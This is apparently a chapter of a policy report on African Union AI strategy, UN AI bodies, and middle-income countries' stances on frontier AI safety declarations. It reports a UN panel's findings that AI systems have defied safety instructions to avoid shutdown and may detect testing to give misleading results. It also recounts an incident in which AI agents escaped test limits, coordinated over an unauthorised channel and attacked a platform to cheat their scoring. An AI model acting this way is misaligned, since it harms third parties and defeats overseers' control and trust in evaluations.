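The sentence promising technical standards for safety and security did not change. Governments may have agreed with it or thought it not worth arguing over. The AU made safety more prominent by adding a "Call for Action" to the summary, which assigns the annual safety conference to the Commission and the rules for advanced systems to member states. But the text concerns what African governments should do, and no frontier developer had to respond to it.

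The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, was meanwhile working on a white paper and roadmap. The white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*, was backed by a panel of ten African experts whose remit was to promote common approaches to regulating new technologies. Agency staff also contributed to the continental strategy, which cites a 2021 report by the panel but not the white paper. The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, has since added its own decisions on AI, so the AU's views on AI regulation are now spread across at least three places. Dersso and Habu (2026) work for Amani Africa, a think tank in Addis Ababa that follows the council closely. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, they warn that so many initiatives could leave the AU with a fragmented policy.

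### What exists as the first phase ends

When the AU adopted the strategy, it counted six members with a national AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted twelve national strategies and three national policies in September 2025. The OECD's table for April 2026 lists 17 countries with a strategy, or 16 without Lesotho, which it also lists as still developing one. By any of these counts, most of the AU's 55 members have no national AI strategy.

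The AU's strategy doesn't explain the whole increase. According to its annex, six of the eleven countries that the OECD lists and the AU did not were already developing AI policies in 2024, including Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. The OECD also dates the strategies of Ghana, Tunisia and Zimbabwe to 2023 or earlier, so some of the apparent growth is a difference in counting. The continental strategy may have mattered more to countries that started later, such as Lesotho and Zambia.

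Other governments are still working on their strategies. At the end of November, Gabon's officials were reviewing a draft for 2026 to 2030 (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). South Africa, which had raised AI at the G20 a year earlier, withdrew its draft policy in April 2026. The withdrawal left the country off the World Bank's map of countries with a strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*). In November, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised an action plan within 90 days.

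*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored twenty countries on a twelve-point scale covering funding, institutions, legal basis and monitoring. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had added budgets, laws or ways to check progress. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest. A shortage of specialists who can assess AI systems is part of the problem, and the Global Index on Responsible AI treats weak institutions as the main obstacle in Africa, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*.

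The most useful evidence on the AU's own work is the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026). Ministers on the council met on 16 April, with eight months of the strategy's first phase left. They welcomed the strategy, asked member states to move faster, and listed things the Commission should speed up or look into. The table compares some of the AU's plans with their status in 2026.

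| What the AU planned | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| National AI strategies | 16 or 17 of 55 members had one by April |
| An AI advisory board | An advisory group on AI, governance, peace and security was at work |
| Centres of excellence, including one for AI safety and security | In April ministers told the Commission to "explore" a centre of excellence on AI |
| A regional fund for responsible AI | In April ministers asked the Commission to speed up the creation of a fund |
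| An African AI readiness index | Still planned in May |

The AU had planned to create the board and designate centres of excellence by the end of 2026. It set no such deadline for the fund or the index. The last row comes from *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online register of AI policies. The index matters because the AU intended to use it to measure its members' progress, and the review is due next year.

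Funding is the weakest part of the strategy. The AU attached no budget to it and expected to raise money from governments, donors and companies. The fund that ministers requested in April would pay for infrastructure and start-ups, with no mention of testing models. In May, a report by the French development agency and the Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan policy organisation, called for a separate $200 million fund to build African capacity to govern AI. According to iAfrica (2026), the report found that Africa's capacity to regulate had grown significantly but had not given it much influence over global AI rules.

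The AU has meanwhile turned to Google for help training public officials in AI, according to TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*. The outlet asks whether the training will teach governments to govern foreign systems or to develop their own. They may instead mainly learn to use Google's systems. Google builds frontier models, so officials who had to assess those models would need some training from elsewhere.

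In February 2026, the AU's heads of state also endorsed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as "Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health". Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questions whether the AU has the institutions to turn this leadership into binding policy. Judging by the April communiqué, it does not yet have them.

### Can 55 states take one position?

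The AU's planned Common African Position on AI is the best test of whether the strategy helps African states negotiate together. The position is meant to cover AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the AI advisory group has a role in drafting it and that the Peace and Security Council has asked for it to include issues that affect women. In April 2026 the council was still asking the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of both the position and the study behind it. That was seven years after the request for a common African stance, and less than three months before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

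The AU has shown that it can agree on common positions, having adopted one on how international law applies in cyberspace shortly before the strategy. The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, gives an older example, the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, which set out a single African position on reform of the UN Security Council. Africa still has no permanent seat there, which suggests that agreement among African states may not be enough when other countries hold a veto. In AI, the nearest success is the passage on computing power in the G20's Johannesburg declaration, which concerned access rather than safety.

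Critics can argue that 55 states at different levels of development will never want the same thing from AI. Egypt has built Karnak, a large Arabic language model, and Nigeria is developing a multilingual one called Atlas, but Dersso and Habu point out that nearly half of Africa's people have no electricity. Governments are also taking different approaches to AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*.

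Suppose other countries proposed a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models. Egypt intends Karnak to be an open-weight platform, and might fear that the ban would later be extended to models like its own. A country with no model of its own might object even more strongly, because its universities rely on free foreign models. A government fighting an armed group could decide that the ban was worth its drawbacks. A text that satisfied all three governments would probably be too vague to affect the negotiation.

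African states don't need to agree on everything to benefit from a shared text. ISS thinks the realistic aim is a coordinated "polyphony" of states with different interests. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, sees the continental strategy as a way for African states to state shared priorities and coordinate before the final stages of negotiations. This would save small governments much work. If Lesotho has two officials for all digital policy, they can't write a brief for every meeting in Geneva, but they could read an AU brief and support the parts that suit them.

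This reply is convincing for subjects that the AU has written about. An official from Lesotho could use the strategy to argue for African-language datasets, shared computing power or more African seats. If the same official needed a position on testing before release, they would find a phrase about existential risk but nothing on what to ask for. Taking part becomes less demanding only if somebody has done the work beforehand, and nobody at the AU appears to have done it for frontier safety.

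The AU could fix this omission fairly easily with a short position on whether developers should test models in Swahili and Hausa, which African institutions should see the results, and whom a developer should call when a test goes badly. The AU plans to review its strategy in 2027. As a G20 member, it will also have a seat at the talks that year when Britain tries to negotiate the Manchester Compact, which would include independent safety checks.

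## How much influence do UN panels and dialogues give countries without frontier AI?

In the UN General Assembly, Lesotho's vote counts as much as the United States' vote. If equal representation gives countries without frontier AI some influence over the technology, the effect should be visible there. Since 2023 the UN has adopted a compact and a resolution on AI and set up an advisory body, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. Middle-income countries have had some influence over who sits in these bodies and what they discuss. They have had little chance to bargain over rules for frontier models, because governments gave none of the bodies the power to make rules.

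### From an advisory body to a compact

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from every region and included experts from Brazil, India, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa. They served in a personal capacity. One of the two co-chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google.

The members' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. People have quoted the second number ever since, usually as proof that the South is shut out. It is a fair warning but a rough measure of exclusion. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have belonged to all seven.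 Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not among the 118 because they had signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. The count also covers only presence, the first of the five steps.

The Advisory Body's recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund for AI. In September 2024, governments committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that is part of the UN's Pact for the Future. They left the fund for later.

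### What the resolution lost on the way

The Compact did not settle how the panel and the dialogue would work. Two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, led negotiations on this from January to August 2025. Costa Rica was an upper-middle-income country until July, when the World Bank moved it into the high-income group. Like a G20 president, the two ambassadors wrote the drafts but could not decide the outcome.

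The drafts changed most on what governments should agree on after the dialogue's first meetings. The table is based on *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil-society project that tracked the negotiations draft by draft.

| Version | What would follow the first dialogues |
|---|---|
| Third revision, 24 June 2025 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
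| Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | A declaration, negotiated between governments |
| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

In about two months, the proposed resolution had become a set of understandings. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", which meant that the text would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. A delegation evidently did object, since the passage changed again before August. CADE reports that the idea of a resolution was contentious but does not name the governments that opposed it. The United States is the most likely opponent, though it was surely not the only government that wanted to avoid constraints.

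The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus. The United States could have forced a vote but let the resolution pass. That same morning, it forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, and was the only state to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

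Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes most developing countries. He said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should mistake this for a compromise on its core priorities. He named these as capacity-building and meaningful participation, neither of which is a demand about how frontier models are tested.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

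UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members assess and summarise existing research. Governments asked them to be "policy-relevant" without prescribing policy.

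Twelve of the 40 members listed in the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) come from middle-income countries other than China: Brazil, Cabo Verde, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Senegal, South Africa and Türkiye. Middle-income countries other than China have more than half of the world's people but 30 per cent of the seats. High-income countries have 23 members, low-income countries three and China two.

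Even 30 per cent is a little too high, because the list seems to count members by nationality rather than by where they work. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, is a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Members also don't speak for their governments, so a Philippine minister can't instruct Ressa to put a sentence in the report.

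The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and this time the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly voted 117 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine had a narrower complaint, about the expert Russia had nominated.

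America's usual partners did not follow its lead. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and several other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Britain wanted it to publish its working procedures.

The British request concerned a weakness in the resolution, which does not explain how the Panel should make its rules, so the members have had to invent them. A week after the first report came out, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that it was still unclear how the Panel understood, secured and demonstrated its independence.

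### What the Panel found about frontier models

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. At the United Nations briefing that day, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. She said it expressed the minimum of their concern, because every finding had to satisfy 40 people from different backgrounds.

The Panel's baseline findings are fairly alarming. The Panel warns that capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, and that the gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It expects advanced models to help novices with malicious projects in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. It finds no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at detecting when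 they are being tested, and could then produce misleading results.

The Panel's main complaint about safeguards is that developers assess their own models. They design most of the safety tests and set the thresholds above which they will restrict a model, and no outsider verifies either. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Aviation and medicine have independent assessors, while the safety of frontier AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

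The Panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of its model as "almost none" once the weights are public. For closed models, whose developers keep the weights, it rates that ability as the highest available "but currently insufficient". The low rating for open-weight models is awkward for countries that rely on them because these models are free and nobody can withdraw them. The Panel acknowledges these advantages and wants the safety gap closed, but doesn't say how.

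Some of the findings bear directly on middle-income countries. Current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, so the hypothetical clause about Swahili in the first section addresses a real weakness. Safeguards may also be poorly suited to local crimes, such as the Panel's example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

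Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos model found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Developers restricted such models to selected organisations, mainly for defensive use. A hospital in Lagos that runs the same software depends on one of those organisations to fix it in time.

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, according to the Panel. Middle-income countries share this problem with rich ones but have less money to fix it. The possible remedies the Panel mentions are national and regional AI safety institutes, secondments for regulators, and coalitions of countries that pool their data, money and computing power. At the briefing, Bengio said that countries without frontier models can try to manage the challenge individually, but "there is no chance"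 that they will succeed.

A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. The question was timely because the American government had restored access to Fable 5 the night before. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

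### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, prescribed little. It drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum". Each session ends with a summary by the two co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador, an upper-middle-income country, and Estonia.

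The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs saw. The first is that AI holds great promise, provided that governments weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and need sustained investment. The third is that human rights, above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, which makes the UN a useful place to meet.

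The listed topics were presumably chosen because governments were unlikely to object to them. One of the four thematic discussions in Geneva was about "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but none of the four areas explicitly covers dangerous capabilities, testing before release or keeping AI under human control.

Participants in the UN Global Dialogue did discuss frontier AI safety. Guterres named safety and red lines among his four priorities, according to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings. According to a UN transcript, a co-chair of one session recalled that he had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Civil-society groups wanted the summary to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).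 The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that speakers seldom examined frontier companies' responsibility in a way that would make them accountable, and that the discussion largely left out AI in war and domestic surveillance.

Part of the explanation may be that most governments came mainly for capacity-building. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the meeting, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). That ranking covers all governments, not only middle-income ones, but it fits the Group of 77's stated priorities and the record of Brazil and South Africa at the G20. The other part is that the co-chairs were looking for points of agreement, and the United States was unlikely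 to agree on verification. The White House adviser it sent spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving" deployment.

There were no binding decisions. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for exchanging experience on AI capacity-building. The UN also opened a "partnerships hub", which showcased more than 350 commitments and initiatives, all voluntary.

Some delegations had difficulty getting to Geneva. The UN used voluntary contributions to pay for selected participants from developing countries, and it lists four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. The list includes none of the large AI companies or the governments that oversee them.

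### One demand, followed through the drafts

The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 countries, wanted governments to have more influence over the Scientific Panel. Tony Oweke, who used to represent the bloc in the UN's AI negotiations and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes its proposals in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and more say for governments in nominating the experts. The countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

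Developed countries got their way on how the Panel is linked to the General Assembly. Under the adopted resolution, the Panel's co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views, but the Assembly can't tell them what to study or how. Developing countries did slightly better on nominations. Governments could put forward candidates, as Russia did, but Guterres chose the 40 names and the Assembly voted on them as a single list.

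The developing countries' more general demand for a fair share of the places did get into the text. The fourth revision added language encouraging broad representation of countries at different levels of technological development, particularly developing countries, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The idea remained in the adopted resolution. When the Assembly appointed the Panel seven months after that draft, Mexico's delegate praised the "diversity of levels of technological development represented". Fifteen of the 40 members come from low- and middle-income countries other than China.

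This looks like step three, a change in the wording, and it had a visible result. It is less clear that the result would have been different without it. The public record does not show who proposed the phrase, although the Group of 77 is the most likely source. Guterres would probably have picked a mixed panel anyway, as he did for the Advisory Body in 2023, when no resolution required it. The demands that would have given governments some control over the Panel met fierce opposition and mostly failed, and the one that succeeded required the other side to give up very little.

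Developing countries may have benefited from losing the argument about the link. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an obvious precedent, governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. This gives small countries real influence over the text, but it gives large countries the same influence. If governments had been required to approve the AI Panel's summary, a Brazilian official could have asked for more on Portuguese, but an American official could have asked to delete the passage on developer goodwill, and a Chinese official might have sought changes on open-weight models. The IPCC's reports also take six or seven years, by which time most findings about a frontier model would be out of date.

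### Does a seat for everyone amount to influence?

The UN argues that countries with little AI capacity have had little say in how others govern AI, and that the Dialogue begins to correct this by giving each of them a seat. Some outsiders agree. In a closed discussion among policy experts in late July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, more than one participant saw the Geneva talks as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Other participants found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

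The UN defends the absence of negotiation on similar grounds, arguing that formal bargaining would impose constraints and that without them every country can take part on an equal footing. Countries do get equal speaking time, but a small country's best asset in a negotiation is that the others need it to agree, or at least not to object. Kenya, for example, can refuse to join a consensus on a declaration until somebody adds a line about languages. When two ambassadors write down their own observations instead, Kenya has no agreement to withhold, and the powerful countries have no reason to offer it anything. This suits the United States and China, which can attend without having to concede anything.

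A harder objection is that negotiation would not help much either, because General Assembly resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Group of 77 and its allies probably have the votes to pass one demanding independent tests of every frontier model, but the United States would vote against it and American developers would carry on as before. The vote of 117 to two already showed that a large majority does little to sway the United States. If the Assembly diluted resolution 79/325 to keep American support, which seems likely but is unproven, that support lasted less than six months.

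The UN's defenders need to show that these bodies can matter without binding anyone. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) makes a reasonable attempt. It accepts that the UN process can't constrain the United States or China, and argues that its value lies in helping other countries agree on common technical baselines. It cites Costa Rica's proposal in Geneva for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, under which countries would adopt shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and methods for evaluating models in several languages.

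UN panels and dialogues could give countries without frontier AI modest but useful influence by helping them agree on common requirements. If eighty countries asked for the same incident report when a model did something dangerous, a developer that sells in most of them might find it easier to comply than to argue. It would then have to start recording incidents, even if the United States had not signed on. Developers would be more likely to refuse if each country used a different form. However, the co-chairs' areas of convergence refer only to "interoperable approaches" in general, and someone still has to draft a common form.

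The Panel's report may be more useful to these countries than the Dialogue is. The African Union still has no position on testing frontier models, but its members' officials can now cite 40 scientists, including Americans and Chinese, for the claims that safeguards are weaker in poorly resourced languages and that nobody outside the companies checks their thresholds. Governments need such arguments to get a subject onto an agenda. Their statements at the General Assembly and the Security Council later in 2026 would show whether they have used them.

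Through the UN bodies, middle-income countries have reached step three of the five on the Panel's membership, though there is some doubt about how much credit they deserve. On capacity-building they have reached step two, since the subject now has its own place in the Dialogue. On frontier safety they have reached only step one. The subject is on the UN's agenda, but scientists and Guterres did more to put it there than any middle-income government.

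Participants at a side event in Geneva credited the UN and similar forums with creating places to exchange views, according to the Global Network Initiative's report of the event. But they also said these forums have not yet moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for the communities that AI affects.

### The missing fund and the next session

Most governments asked for capacity-building, so funding for it is a fair test of whether the UN process can deliver even on its own terms. The Advisory Body proposed a global fund in 2024. On 1 July 2026 Guterres promised proposals "soon" to help countries build capacity, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later in Geneva he announced the pledge on child safety and the capacity-building network, but only "pressed for" a Global Fund for AI, in the UN's words.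 The UN's account of the outcome mentions no contributions to the fund.

If the money came, its effect on frontier safety would depend on how it was spent. The Panel suggests such a fund could help coalitions of countries pool the data, capital, computing power, energy and talent that developing AI now requires. As with the G20's AI for Africa Initiative, chips alone would not let Kenya check a developer's claims. A dozen trained evaluators with secure access to a frontier model would cost far less and might give the country something to bargain with. The areas of convergence include investment in "technical and institutional capacity", which could mean either chips or evaluators.

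The second Dialogue, to be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, matters more than the first because its co-chairs must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". Unlike a co-chairs' summary, such a text would need governments' agreement, so Brazil, India or Kenya could hold out for a sentence on testing models in more languages, or on sharing the results with institutes outside the United States and Britain.

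On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair the 2027 dialogue. The World Bank classes both countries as high-income, so middle-income countries will have to influence the dialogue as participants, without the drafting role El Salvador had in 2026. Saint Kitts and Nevis may well be sympathetic to countries that build no AI, since it belongs to the Group of 77 and has only about 50,000 people.

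The understandings will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session opening in September 2027, where governments can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. Guterres, who has pushed for the Dialogue harder than anyone, leaves office at the end of this month. Chatham House points out that his successor can't abolish it, because the Assembly created it, but could quietly give it less priority.

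## Where do middle-income governments stand on frontier AI safety?

Middle-income governments have no common position on frontier AI safety. Most want wider access to AI, and many want a say in its rules, but they disagree about whether frontier models need international control and who should exercise it. On 21 September 2026, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed a call for mandatory tests of frontier models before release. Three days later, Nigeria's vice-president told the UN General Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia".

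### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The disagreement was less visible in 2023, when Britain hosted the first of a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park. According to Computer Weekly, 28 governments and the European Union agreed there on a declaration that warned of "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse of AI and unintended problems of control. The signatories included Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, as well as the United States and China. Several of the largest middle-income countries therefore accepted early on that frontier AI could be dangerous.

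Governments issued two statements at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU adopted one on cooperation in the science of AI safety, and the list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) includes no middle-income country. India and Indonesia were among the 27 countries that signed the other, looser statement with the EU. It listed factors that might matter in judging a frontier model's risks, such as its capabilities, its safeguards and the larger system around it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* found that this statement gave few specifics.

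The summits' focus was also beginning to shift away from safety alone. In the Seoul Declaration, published by the UK government, leaders promised to advance "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity" together. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 64 signatories, including China and the African Union Commission, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in which safety was one adjective in a list. The United States and Britain did not sign, and a British spokesperson complained that the text had too little of practical use on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. India then hosted the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026, which focused more on the Global South.

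South Korea and France, both high-income countries, hosted the two summits at which safety lost its central place. The American government had also changed hands three weeks before the Paris summit. India, the first middle-income country to host a summit in the series, confirmed a change that was already under way. This order of events doesn't quite support the conclusion that middle-income countries shifted the summits' focus by joining in large numbers. As host, India reached the second of the five steps, setting the agenda, on the impact of AI but not on frontier safety.

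In New Delhi, safety came up mostly at side events. At one of them, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Malaysia had used its chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to set up a regional AI safety network. Josephine Teo, a minister from high-income Singapore, said that small states can't dictate the rules for systems that come from elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into policy and work with others on standards.

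The summits also took place amid considerable mistrust. In *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance* (2026), Alison Gillwald, founder of the think tank Research ICT Africa, responds to Mark Carney's appeal to the middle powers. She points out that countries in the Global South had complained for decades about the uneven rules that Carney was now denouncing. She asks what Canada and its friends can offer these countries that BRICS can't, and notes that middle powers did nothing when the United States excluded South Africa from the 2026 G20. A government that shares her view will wonder who benefits when rich countries propose new rules for AI.

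### The September call

The leaders of two rich countries, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models as governments gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Stubb said that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that they should cooperate.

The timing was partly due to an accident at OpenAI in July. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, when the AI agents broke out of their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two American research groups, found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message channel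 and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was automatically scored so that they could cheat.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
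2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

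This goes well beyond the G20 declarations, none of which covered testing before release. The first demand is a little odd, though, because the signatories asked companies to make testing mandatory, and a company can waive a test it imposes on itself. Only a law could make testing compulsory for all developers, and the governments best placed to pass one, those of the United States and China, did not sign.

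Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at the launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Five of the countries were middle-income: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Excluding China, these five have roughly 5% of the population of the world's middle-income countries, of which there are about a hundred. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan were not among the signatories.

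By 25 September the list had grown to 26 countries, according to Perspektif, including France, which joined on the 23rd. Britain, Italy and Poland had still not joined.

Neither Brazil nor India seems to have given a public reason for staying out at the launch. India may have stayed out because it belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. In June the US State Department published a Pax Silica declaration in which nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That is more countries than had joined Stubb and Støre's call by late September. But membership can't be the whole explanation, because GovConExec also lists Finland, Norway, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as members, and all five signed the September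 call.

Staying out may not mean rejection either. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists France, Japan and Britain among the absentees, but France signed a day later, and all three signed a similar text in November. India may have disliked joining an initiative started by others, or its officials may not have cleared the wording in time.

### Who asked for "all regions"?

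Two passages in the September call seem to reflect the concerns of countries without frontier AI. One is the leaders' promise that closer oversight would not leave some countries further behind in sharing AI's benefits. The other is the clause on evaluation for countries "across all regions". If Kenya or South Africa asked for either passage, middle-income countries reached step three by changing the wording. If not, they reached only step one by adding their names to a text that Finland and Norway had initiated.

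It is unclear who asked for the two passages. The strongest evidence that middle-income countries influenced them is circumstantial. The access passage matches what South Africa had sought at the G20 and what the Group of 77 had sought at the UN. Finnish and Norwegian officials also wanted signatures from outside Europe, and may have included both passages to get them. In that case, Kenyan officials would not have had to ask for the passages, so the drafts would not show their influence.

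There are other explanations for the language about capacity and regions. Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, all high-income countries, also signed, and they have an interest in not leaving evaluation to Americans and Europeans. Small European countries share that interest. Iceland, with fewer than half a million people, is no more likely than Moldova to test a frontier model by itself. Diplomats have also used similar language in UN texts for years, so a drafter in Oslo could have added it out of habit.

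The clause on evaluation is also vague about what these countries would get. Kenya would have access to "trusted evaluation" whether the British institute sent it a summary of test results or Kenyan evaluators examined the model themselves. With only a summary, Kenya would still depend on someone else's choice of tests, which might not cover Swahili.

### Paris: the companies sign

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting in Paris on the safety of advanced AI, which most participants joined by video. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting declaration (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

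None of the nine governments was middle-income. The table shows the countries that signed each text, by income group.

| Income group | September call, at launch | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | 8: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
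| Upper-middle | 4: Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | 0 |
| Lower-middle | 1: Kenya | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 1: Sierra Leone |
| Total | 20 | 9 |

None of the five middle-income countries that signed the Nordic text in September signed the French one in November. It seems unlikely that they had turned against safety rules in seven weeks. Macron may not have invited them, or they may have seen little point in signing a smaller text after a larger one. Most of the rich September signatories, including Germany and Australia, did not sign either. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who hopes that Kenya and South Africa can influence developers through such declarations, because no middle-income government signed the one that developers were willing to sign.

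The Paris declaration is weaker on testing than the September call. The developers agreed to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practices. A company could reasonably conclude that it already does this. The signatories also dropped the idea of an international institution, and agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak.

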